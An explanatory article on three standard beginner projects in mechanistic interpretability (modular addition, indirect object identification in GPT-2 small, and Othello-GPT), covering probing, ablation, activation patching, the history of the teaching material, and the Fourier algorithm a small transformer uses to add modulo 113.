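# First projects in mechanistic interpretability: modular addition, indirect object identification and Othello-playing models

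## What are the three tasks, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes, using its weights and internal activations. The weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. The activations are numbers the network produces as it processes a particular input. Since 2022, many newcomers have started with one of three well-studied problems: adding two numbers modulo a prime, choosing the right name to finish a sentence, and naming a legal move in the board game Othello. The models are all transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models. All three problems are easy for a person or an ordinary computer program, so learners can work out the right answer themselves and concentrate on how the network arrives at it.

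### The three tasks

In the arithmetic task, the model receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to 112, and must output (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37, much as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on inputs of the form "a b =" and read its answer at the position of the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

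Indirect object identification (IOI) uses ordinary English sentences. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, meaning the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is a general language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It picked up the ability as a by-product of learning to predict the next piece of text.

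Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on IOI is 79.7%. The gap probably comes from differences in scoring, since a model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank "the" or "them" above both.

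Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the centre, and each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on game transcripts, each a list of squares such as C5 or E3. The model's task is to extend the list with a legal move. Its input contains no board, colours or rules, yet the legality of a move depends on which discs the earlier moves have flipped. Most later work uses a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so nothing in its training favoured good play. Its top-scoring move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training.

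| | Modular addition | Name task | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | small transformer | GPT-2 small | Othello-GPT |
| Layers | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 768 | 512 |
| Vocabulary | 113 numbers and "=" | about 50,000 word pieces | 60 squares |
| Parameters (approximate) | 0.2 million | 120 million | 25 million |
| Training | this task only | general text prediction | this task only |

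The parameter counts for the addition and Othello models are estimates from their dimensions. The last row matters more than the sizes. The addition network learned only from addition problems, but GPT-2 small does many other things, so researchers first have to isolate a task, which they define by the sentences they choose.

### One token's path through the model

A transformer works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. In the Othello model, a token is a square. In GPT-2 small, it is usually a word or part of a word, together with the space before it. The example sentence splits into 14 tokens, and each name is a single token. Researchers choose single-token names so that the whole answer fits into one prediction.

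For the tenth token, the second " John", the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers in a table. This vector is the token's embedding. The model adds a second vector that encodes position ten, and the sum is the starting value of that position's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of the 14 positions has its own residual stream. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda compares the residual stream to shared memory, since layers have no other way to pass on information. Because layers only add to it, the final vector is the starting value plus the layers' contributions, which researchers can examine one by one.

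Each of the twelve layers has two parts, and attention comes first. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. To determine where the information comes from, the head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets, and the shares add up to one. To determine what information moves, the head computes a "value" vector at each of those positions, averages the values according to the shares, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. Heads in GPT-2 small cannot use later positions, so at the second " John", a head can draw on the first " John" eight positions earlier, but not on "gave", which comes next.

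The name task needs this backward match. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the TransformerLens software library, explains why it is hard to tell which name occurs twice at the final token, " to". A head there that gives 0.3 of its attention to each of two Johns collects about the same information as a head that gives 0.6 to a single John. The repetition is much easier to detect at the second " John", where a head only has to check whether the current token has occurred before. Other heads can then move that information to " to", where the model must produce its answer. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this.

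The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer follows the attention heads and transforms each position separately. It maps the 768 numbers onto 3,072 neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron, maps the result back to 768 numbers and adds it to the residual stream. Because the layer moves no information between positions, attention in the addition network has to bring a and b to the equals sign before the 512 neurons there can help combine them.

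After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. It predicts the eleventh token from the vector at the second " John" and the answer, "Mary", from the vector at " to". So the second " John" can influence the answer only through information that attention heads carry forward from it.

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. TransformerLens gives numbers for a near-identical sentence in which John gives "a bottle of milk". The logit for " Mary" is 18.09 and the logit for " John" is 15.35, with probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, and e to the power 2.74 is about 15, so "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John". Most work on the name task reports this difference instead of the raw probability. A component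 that only makes names in general more likely raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels in the subtraction and the difference measures the model's preference between the two names.

### Probes, ablation and patching

Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in these models, but they can't understand how a model works just by reading a table of 120 million numbers. They therefore rely on three basic kinds of experiment.

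A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations; a linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them. Suppose a learner suspects that GPT-2 small represents the second " John" as a repeat. The learner collects a few thousand sentences, half with a repeated name at that position and half with a new one, and saves the position's 768 activations after, say, the fourth layer. The learner then trains a linear probe to separate the two halves. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations contain information about whether the name is a repeat.

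A probe's success in reading information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes detect correlations and can succeed on activations that have no causal effect on the output. One reason is that traces of the input survive almost any processing. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether each Othello square was black, white or empty, using the activations of a network with random weights. The probes were wrong about 27% of the time after the first layer, compared with 47% for answering "empty" every time, even though the network had learned nothing and was not using the board state. A powerful probe can also compute the answer itself. Given activations that only store a and b, it could learn to add them, whether or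 not the model does. A fair test therefore compares probe results on the trained network with those on an untrained one, then changes the activations to see whether the output changes.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see how the model's output changes. The addition network represents numbers using waves of a few frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues identified five key frequencies that it relies on. Deleting any one of the five from the logits sharply raised the network's error, while deleting all the other frequencies slightly lowered it. It takes both results to show that the network needs these five frequencies and no others.

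Choosing what to put in a removed component's place is difficult, and zero is often a poor choice. Nanda gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers may depend on it as a constant, so setting it to zero could ruin the model's performance on every task. Wang and colleagues instead used average activations, taken over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Mark gave a drink to". Every original sentence repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved that information.

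A small effect from ablation is hard to interpret, because a component can do important work in the intact model even if removing it changes little. When Wang and colleagues removed the three heads that contribute most directly to the right name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. This compensation by later components is known as self-repair.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to test whether this changes the output. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting interpretability methods to non-experts, describes the method as two prompts and three runs. In the name task, John gives the drink in the first prompt, and the answer is "Mary". The second prompt is identical except that Mary gives the drink, and the answer is "John". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs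 it on the second and records the logits. The third run repeats the second prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the first run. If the output shifts from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two sentences.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer. The two prompts differ only in their tenth token, so replacing the whole residual stream at that position before the first layer is equivalent to swapping the prompt, and the answer has to flip. After the last layer, the same replacement cannot affect the answer, because the model computes it from the position of " to". In between, the information must move from the tenth position to the position of " to", and patching every layer and position in turn shows where this happens.

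Patching can only find what differs between the two prompts. For example, Sharkey and colleagues note that patching between questions about the capitals of France and Italy finds components that separate Paris from Rome, but misses those that establish that the answer is a city. Similarly, both sentences in the John and Mary pair repeat a name, so patching between them would miss a component that detects only that some name has occurred twice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the method.

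### Circuits and faithfulness

These experiments usually aim to find a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one task. Nanda calls the term "fairly fuzzy", and researchers differ on what the components should be. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions. Their circuit for the name task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit, run without the rest of the model, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured it by replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average and computing the logit difference again. They left all the MLP layers in place, so the circuit did not run entirely on its own. The full model's logit difference averages 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit retains 87% of it.

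An account can get a high score and still be wrong or incomplete. If a model had two separate mechanisms that could each do the task alone, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would miss the other. Sharkey and colleagues note that the score also depends on the ablation method. Averaging over many sentences can also hide a poor match on individual ones.

Heads and neurons may not be the right parts to build circuits from, since a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They hope that each feature has one clear meaning, but the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder made GPT-4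 predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

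## Why did these three become the standard first projects?

The three results appeared within about three months of one another. Nanda posted a first write-up on modular addition in August 2022, Li and colleagues released the Othello paper in October, and Wang and colleagues submitted the paper on indirect object identification on 1 November. By the following summer, newcomers could work through exercises with solutions on modular addition and indirect object identification, and choose follow-up projects on all three from a public list. Most of this material came from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation in Berkeley where Wang and colleagues worked, and from two teachers, Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall.

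### From papers to teaching material

Redwood Research was already training newcomers before any of these results came out. Its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), held in January and August 2022, taught machine learning to people interested in AI safety. The January round had 28 participants, and Redwood planned for about 40 in August. A talk at the August round covered the name task more than two months before the paper appeared. McDougall learned about the task there, left a job soon afterwards to work on AI safety full-time, and explained it to students at a Boston bootcamp in early 2023.

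Redwood's next programme had newcomers do research themselves. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 27 October 2022) invited applications for a month of joint work that winter. Participants would explain new behaviours of small models, much as Redwood's staff had done in three earlier studies. Redwood lists these as studies of the name task, a model that checks whether brackets balance, and induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Redwood thought it could now supervise many beginners at once because it could check their explanations with a common method, causal scrubbing, which derives tests from a proposed explanation. The tests can show that an explanation is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

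Nanda made this kind of work possible for people outside such organisations. After leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, Nanda found plenty of free software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals, and so wrote TransformerLens in 2022. The library loads a model such as GPT-2 small and lets the user save any activation, or change it while the model runs. Ablation and patching both depend on these operations. Nanda modelled the core features on Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers used internally.

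Nanda then wrote the name-task notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, with TransformerLens code for readers to copy into their own projects. He also recorded a video, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, with three of the paper's authors. Around the new year, he published a series of posts called "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", aimed mainly at people new to the field.

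McDougall combined these strands in ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator. Its first round had five full-time participants, and its second ran for six weeks in London from 22 May 2023. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall trace the curriculum to Jacob Hilton's deep learning course, Redwood's bootcamp and feedback from the first round. They based much of the interpretability chapter on Nanda's free material.

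Even in this course, students did not start with the three tasks. The chapter on transformers and interpretability took eight days, of which only four were compulsory. In those four, students built a transformer, learned TransformerLens and found induction heads. For the remaining days, they could choose from options that included the name task, modular arithmetic, the bracket model and work on how networks store more features than they have neurons. The chapter's listed highlights did not include Othello. However, when ARENA advertised the course that spring, it used the name-task notebook, an optional two-day project, as its sample of the material.

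### How Nanda's list graded the problems

The 200 problems fall into nine categories, ranging from tiny language models to image classifiers and game-playing agents. Nanda gave each problem a letter for difficulty:

- **A:** a good problem for a beginner with some preparation, taking a few days to two weeks.
- **B:** still approachable for a beginner, but likely to take at least several weeks.
- **C:** harder or less clearly defined, perhaps a two- to three-month internship project, and not recommended for people just starting out.
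- **D:** an ambitious but rough idea that the researcher would first have to turn into a project.

Nanda called these grades rough and subjective, and starred the problems that seemed most exciting. The third category, on models trained to carry out simple algorithms, includes problems based on all three results.

| Problem | Level | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | A | Explain how a network with one hidden layer does modular addition |
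| 3.4 | A | Explain how a one-layer transformer does modular subtraction |
| 3.11 | B, starred | Train one model on several understood tasks, such as addition and subtraction, and compare it with single-task models |
| 3.18 | B, starred | Train a tiny attention-only model on a toy name task and compare its method with GPT-2 small's |
| 3.19 | C, starred | Check whether the answer to 3.18 changes with the random seed, the number of layers or added MLP layers |
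| 3.20 | C, starred | Work out the algorithms inside Othello-GPT |
| 3.31 | B–C, starred | Find the circuits that compute the board and those that use it to choose a move |
| 3.32 | B–C, starred | Explain what Othello-GPT's MLP neurons do |
| 3.33 | B–C, starred | Use Othello-GPT to test general ideas about transformers, such as how they manage space in the residual stream |

Problem 3.4, on modular subtraction, is close to the solved case of modular addition. Only one sign in the arithmetic changes, so a learner can reuse the training code and analysis from the addition work and check whether the same explanation holds.

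Problem 3.18 requires more design work. Researchers already had an account of the real model's method, so they could check whether a toy model would learn the same one, whereas they usually build toy models to learn about real ones. The input is three names between markers, so "John Mary John" should give "Mary". Nanda warned that a model might find a trivial solution, and suggested making half the data sequences of three different names, with one of the three picked at random as the answer. Nanda also suggested starting with a three-layer model.

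Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a symbolic version of the task and found that one layer with two attention heads was enough. Such a model can't use GPT-2 small's method, which needs heads in more than one layer. For toy problems in general, Nanda advises checking that the next smaller model can't also do the task before analysing the larger one.

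Othello was at first a hard problem for beginners. Problem 3.20 is rated C, the level that Nanda advised beginners to avoid, although its entry includes two possible simplifications, a smaller model and linear probes in place of the more complex ones that Li and colleagues mainly used. Nanda then worked on Othello-GPT, released code for others to build on, and added problems 3.31 to 3.33, which break the original question into parts. Jay Bailey's public table of the problems also lists trying one of Nanda's Othello projects as a level A problem.

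The same table lists eleven further extensions of the name-task paper, three at level A, four at B and four at C. One of the A problems is to look for the same circuit in language models trained at Stanford, and the learner could copy Redwood's code almost exactly to do it. People could put their names next to a problem they were working on, but only one of these eleven has a name beside it, and none of the five Othello entries does. Signing up was voluntary, so the names are weak evidence of how many people tried the problems.

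Nanda starred the toy name task and every Othello problem in the list, but neither of the level A problems on modular arithmetic. The introduction to their category explains that Nanda was "less excited about algorithmic problem interpretability in general" than about some other categories, but thought it a great place to start and practise. Nanda also guessed that the wave analysis used on modular addition would not carry over to other problems, though some of the ways of thinking would. Nanda thought good research on a toy problem should start from something puzzling in larger models, reproduce it in the simplest setting that still shows it, and lead to predictions that researchers can check elsewhere. Modular subtraction does none of this, so it was on the list mainly as practice from the beginning.

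### What made them practical for beginners

None of the three tasks needs much computing power. The addition network is small enough to train from scratch as part of an exercise, and GPT-2 small runs in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a web browser. Nanda wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon and told participants to copy the TransformerLens demo into a Colab notebook with a free graphics processor, pick a problem from the list and skip technical set-up.

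Experiments on small models also run quickly. In *Transformer Lens*, the early documentation for the TransformerLens library, Nanda writes that the aim is to make the gap between an idea and its result as short as possible, so that research can "feel like play". A learner who can test a guess within minutes has time for many wrong guesses, which matters in a subject where people easily convince themselves of attractive but false explanations.

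It also helps that learners can work out the right answers themselves. In Othello, a short program can give the state of every square after every move, so a learner can automatically check over thousands of games whether a neuron responds to a particular pattern of discs. Knowing the right answers doesn't explain how the model gets them, and Nanda did not expect the addition network to use waves. But once researchers had published explanations, later learners could compare their own work with them. Developers of new interpretability methods could do the same, and Nanda hoped that well-understood circuits would serve as test cases.

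Each task also teaches different techniques. In modular addition, the learner looks for regular patterns in the weights and works out the algorithm from them. The name task, as ARENA teaches it, introduces direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component directly adds to one name's score relative to the other's. It also introduces activation patching and path patching, a variant that changes only the information passing along a chosen route between components. Othello gives practice in using probes and in editing the representations they find to see whether the model's moves change accordingly. A student who does all three has used most of the field's basic methods as of 2023.

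### How McDougall turned the name-task paper into exercises

McDougall's method was to start from existing code, reproduce the result, and then divide the work into exercises. For the name task, the existing code was Nanda's notebook. Reproducing the main results took one intense weekend, and most of the programming went into path patching. McDougall found that path patching had many variants, some of them complicated, and chose the simplest as the first exercise. In it, the student patches only the direct route from a component to the final residual stream, which shows how the component affects the output when its effect doesn't pass through later layers. McDougall later combined the variants in a single function that could reproduce the paper's results for the minimal circuit.

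The exercises closely follow McDougall's own experience of learning the material. Places where McDougall got stuck often became hints, and ideas needed to write a piece of code became separate exercises. Each section is meant to end with something satisfying, such as a plot or text from a language model, rather than just a passed test.

McDougall looked for topics that were active areas of research, taught both theory and programming, and needed little computing power. McDougall rejected causal tracing, which he considered influential but no longer very active. He also objected that students would have to carry out an exact procedure containing few new ideas, and that the obvious model to use was Redwood's bracket classifier, whose published analysis was very long and depended on details of that one model. McDougall seems to have meant causal scrubbing, since these last two objections fit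 that method, and causal tracing is another name for activation patching, which the name-task exercises do teach.

By 2024 McDougall had used the same three steps for exercises on sparse autoencoders and on function vectors, which are internal vectors that can make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. ARENA has added newer topics to its 2026 course.

From July 2023, McDougall also set monthly puzzles, each with a small trained model whose algorithm the learner had to discover. The first model recognised palindromes. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) collects later puzzles on finding the first unique character in a sequence, adding numbers, sorting lists, keeping running totals and decoding Caesar ciphers, which shift each letter by a fixed amount. McDougall published each solution only after the month ended, so participants had no finished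 explanation to follow. The puzzles were meant for practice with standard tools, not new research. David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University has revived the format and credits McDougall's series as the inspiration (Bau Lab, *Mech Interp Puzzles*). Its problems include finding the largest number in a list and counting the different symbols in a sequence.

### Did the modular addition work draw people in?

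Nanda later judged that much of the modular addition work's value came from helping the field grow. The paper was one of the first two on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine learning conference, and it received more than 100 citations in under a year. Nanda's Twitter posts about it had about 300,000 views and 1,000 likes. At least one person Nanda supervised in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, had entered the field because of the paper.

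These figures are evidence that many people heard about the work, but much weaker evidence of how many changed direction because of it. Nanda discounted many of the citations because authors often cited the paper only to show that the field existed. There was also only one scholar, who might have entered the field another way. Several later papers are better evidence of influence because they built directly on the results. They include studies of whether other networks learn the same algorithm.

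Nanda also thought the choice of topic had been partly lucky. Grokking, the sudden change from memorising to generalising, already interested researchers outside interpretability, and it happened to occur in models small enough to reverse-engineer. An equally thorough analysis of a model that sorts lists would probably have attracted far less attention.

### Merit and accident

O'Rourke and McDougall explain the popularity of mechanistic interpretability as a whole by its quick feedback, low computing needs and many open problems, but they also say that newcomers choose it partly because programmes like ARENA have produced so much teaching material. Within months of the 2023 course, the exercise site had had more than 2,800 visitors and ARENA's online group had over 300 members. The exercises had grown partly out of Nanda's notebooks, and six of the fifteen people in one of Nanda's MATS groups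 named them among their three most helpful resources.

Besides their practical advantages, these three tasks were each connected to a question that researchers already cared about. Modular addition was connected to the question of why networks suddenly generalise, indirect object identification to whether anyone could explain a behaviour of a real language model, and Othello to whether a model trained only on moves learns anything about the board. The practical advantages explain why beginners start with small models and checkable tasks, but other tasks had them too. The bracket model was also small, with right answers that were easy to check, and both Redwood and ARENA used it in teaching. McDougall's puzzles about sorting and ciphers also had these advantages.

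There were also few alternatives to these projects. Around the end of 2022, Nanda counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in real language models, including the one for indirect object identification, so a teacher who wanted a worked example from such a model had almost nothing else to choose from.

Personal connections probably explain much of the rest. Nanda taught modular addition after doing the research, and Redwood taught the name task while its staff were still finishing the paper. Othello is the best evidence that merit also mattered, because it came from a group outside this circle. Nanda took it up because it was more complex than any algorithmic model researchers understood well, but still seemed manageable. But it became accessible to beginners only after Nanda worked on it and shared the code. The bracket model could easily have taken Othello's place if Nanda had spent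 those months on it instead.

After the first year or two, familiarity became another advantage. Researchers who test new methods for finding circuits now choose the name task partly because so many others have studied it, and university courses such as Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* teach the paper. In 2026 the TransformerLens front page still directs newcomers to the name-task tutorial and the list of 200 problems, although Nanda marked the list as out of date in July 2024.

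## How does a small transformer learn to add modulo 113?

Interpretability researchers took up modular arithmetic from research on generalisation, a network's ability to answer questions it has not seen in training. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables that give the result of an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, for every pair of inputs. The network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

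In their most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for division. It got almost all of its training examples right within 1,000 updates, but its accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until about 100,000 updates and took close to a million to catch up. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 updates would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The researchers named this late jump in accuracy "grokking".

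The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough. When the task was to combine permutations of five objects and 25–30% of the table was used for training, each 1% cut in the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most other changes to training.

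Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. When they joined each number to the one eight higher, the line ran around a circle. This was a clue to what the network had learned, but they did not work out how the network used the circle.

### A simpler network

To make the network easier to analyse, Nanda and colleagues used one layer instead of two and left out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the mathematics. They trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830 sums. It processed all of them before each update, so each update was one epoch, a full pass through the training data. Strong weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per update.

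Training ran for 40,000 epochs on 30% of the pairs, with the other 70% held out for testing. The network soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization, called grokking, occurred with each of five different random starting points.

### Addition as rotation

The network's method is like turning a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. Adding 50 and 80 means turning the dial 50 marks from 0, then another 80. The first 113 of those 130 marks make a full turn, which brings the dial back to 0. The remaining 17 take it to 17, which is 130 modulo 113.

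A network can store a position on the dial as two numbers, a cosine and a sine. For a chosen frequency k, the number a becomes the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. At frequency 1, each step moves one mark around the dial, and at frequency 14, each step moves 14 marks. The embedding table can hold these values directly, with only 113 entries for each wave, so the network doesn't have to learn the sine function in general.

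At frequency 1, 50 becomes (−0.935, 0.354) and 80 becomes (−0.261, −0.965). The network must now combine the two rotations, and the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry give the result:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Putting in the numbers gives 0.59 for the cosine and 0.81 for the sine, which are the coordinates of 17.

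These identities require the network to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. This is the hard part, because most of a transformer only multiplies activations by fixed weights and adds the results. The attention heads do some of it. At the equals sign, each head splits nearly all its attention between a and b, and a's share is close to 0.5 + g(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), where g is a constant, if we ignore a shift in the wave's starting point. Suppose the head copies cos(wa) from one position and cos(wb) from the other. Its output is then

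½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + g(cos(wa) − cos(wb))²

and expanding the square produces a term in cos(wa)cos(wb), one of the products the identities need. Nanda and colleagues found two of the four heads creating products in this way. The other two mainly strengthen the waves already in the embedding.

The MLP layer supplies the rest. Each of its neurons applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The bend at zero has an effect similar to squaring, and the square of a sum contains a product. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested this on a simpler network without attention, trained with ReLU to add modulo 23. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squaring, but fell to about 4% with cubing or a function with no bend, no better than guessing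 among 23 answers.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

On the dial, this means turning back by c marks and measuring how close the dial comes to its starting point. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Since c is not an input, cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights, one pair for each candidate, so the output layer only has to multiply by weights and add. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure Fourier multiplication, after the mathematics of breaking repeating patterns into waves.

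### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 1, the correct answer 17 scores 1 and its neighbour 18 scores 0.9985. To make 17 ten times as probable as 18, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 1,500. That would require large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

Using a single higher frequency only moves the near-tie to a different number. At frequency 14, the score for 18 falls to 0.71, but the score for 25 is now 0.998. This is because 25 is eight more than 17, and eight steps of 14 marks make 112, one short of a full turn. Because 113 is prime, every frequency gives the same set of 113 scores in a different order, so some wrong answer always scores almost as high as the correct one.

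The solution is to add up several frequencies whose near-ties fall on different numbers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 50 + 80, they give these scores:

| Frequency | 17 (correct) | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1.000 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1.000 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
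| 42 | 1.000 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1.000 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together only at 17. The total for 18 drops to −1.97. The strongest wrong answers are now 1 and 33, each sixteen steps from 17, and they reach only 2.59. Even without any scaling, this gap makes 17 about eleven times as probable as either of them. The table gives the frequencies equal weight, whereas in the trained network the largest weight is about 1.6 times the smallest.

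The frequencies vary from one trained network to another. Four other networks with the same design but different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31.

### The evidence that the network works this way

Nanda said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that he needed about a week and a half of studying the weights to find the algorithm, and another week or two to refine it. His explanation could still have been wrong, so he and his colleagues gathered four kinds of evidence to check it.

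The researchers began by looking for waves in the weights and activations. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of 113 values as a sum of waves with up to 56 different frequencies. A random embedding would use all 56 about equally, but the trained one had substantial weight at only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. The attention patterns and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs a and b changed. These patterns make it likely that the network uses an algorithm based on waves, but they don't show which one.

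More specific evidence came from the matrix that converts the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. The matrix could depend on up to 113 independent combinations of neurons, but it was closely approximated using only ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The approximation error was less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. If the network uses this algorithm, the ten combinations should match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these functions accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variation in each. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits over all possible pairs.

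The account fitted most individual neurons, but not all. The researchers tried to describe each neuron with a formula containing only waves of a single frequency and products of two such waves. The formula captured more than 85% of the variation for 433 of the 512 neurons (85%), but the other 79 remained without a good description. Neurons tuned to one frequency also affected the output almost entirely through that frequency.

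A good fit, like a probe's success, does not show what the network uses. The researchers therefore replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, which rises as the network gives the right answer less probability. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024, compared with 4.7 for guessing evenly among the 113 possible answers.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | rises by 3% |
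| Keep only the parts of the neurons that match cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | falls by 77% |
| Remove every frequency from the logits except the key ones | falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten combinations of neurons | falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten combinations and keep everything else | rises to 5.27 |

The last two rows are the most convincing. With only ten combinations of neurons, the network did better than before, and without them it did worse than guessing. The improvements suggest that what the network computes outside the algorithm is mostly noise.

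Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with two-layer networks, other moduli and other amounts of training data. They concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay used some version of the algorithm, though the fit was weaker in some networks. One network trained on 80% of the pairs used only two frequencies, and the predicted cosines explained just 64% of the variation in its logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training instead of shrinking weights, also matched the algorithm less cleanly. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the main network than for the claim that all such networks work in exactly the same way.

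### What happens during training

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the same network. They defined two measures, both based on removing waves from the logits:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It shows how well the network would do if it relied on the Fourier algorithm alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It shows how well the network can answer those pairs without the algorithm.

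Excluded loss relies on the assumption that memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so removing five should do them little harm. Nanda acknowledged on AXRP that this isn't guaranteed, since memorisation could happen to use those five. But the measurements support the assumption, because excluded loss closely followed ordinary training loss early in training, when the network had presumably only memorised.

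The two measures divide training into three phases. During memorisation, up to about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss both fall. Restricted loss stays high, so the waves that the final network depends on do not yet help it predict answers. Test loss is higher than random guessing would give. Nanda explained that to match random guessing, a network would have to recognise that a pair is unfamiliar and spread its probability evenly across the possible answers. Training does not reward this, so the network makes confident wrong predictions.

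Circuit formation follows, from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss barely change, but excluded loss rises, which means that the network increasingly depends on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss and the total size of the weights start to fall. The algorithm is taking shape, but memorisation still adds so much noise to the output that test answers remain wrong.

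In the cleanup phase, from about epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops. The network already has a working algorithm by this point, and weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with it. The sudden drop therefore comes at the end of a long, gradual change. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, which suggests that the algorithm is still improving, so the boundary between the phases is not exact. In the four repeat runs, memorisation also ended near epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

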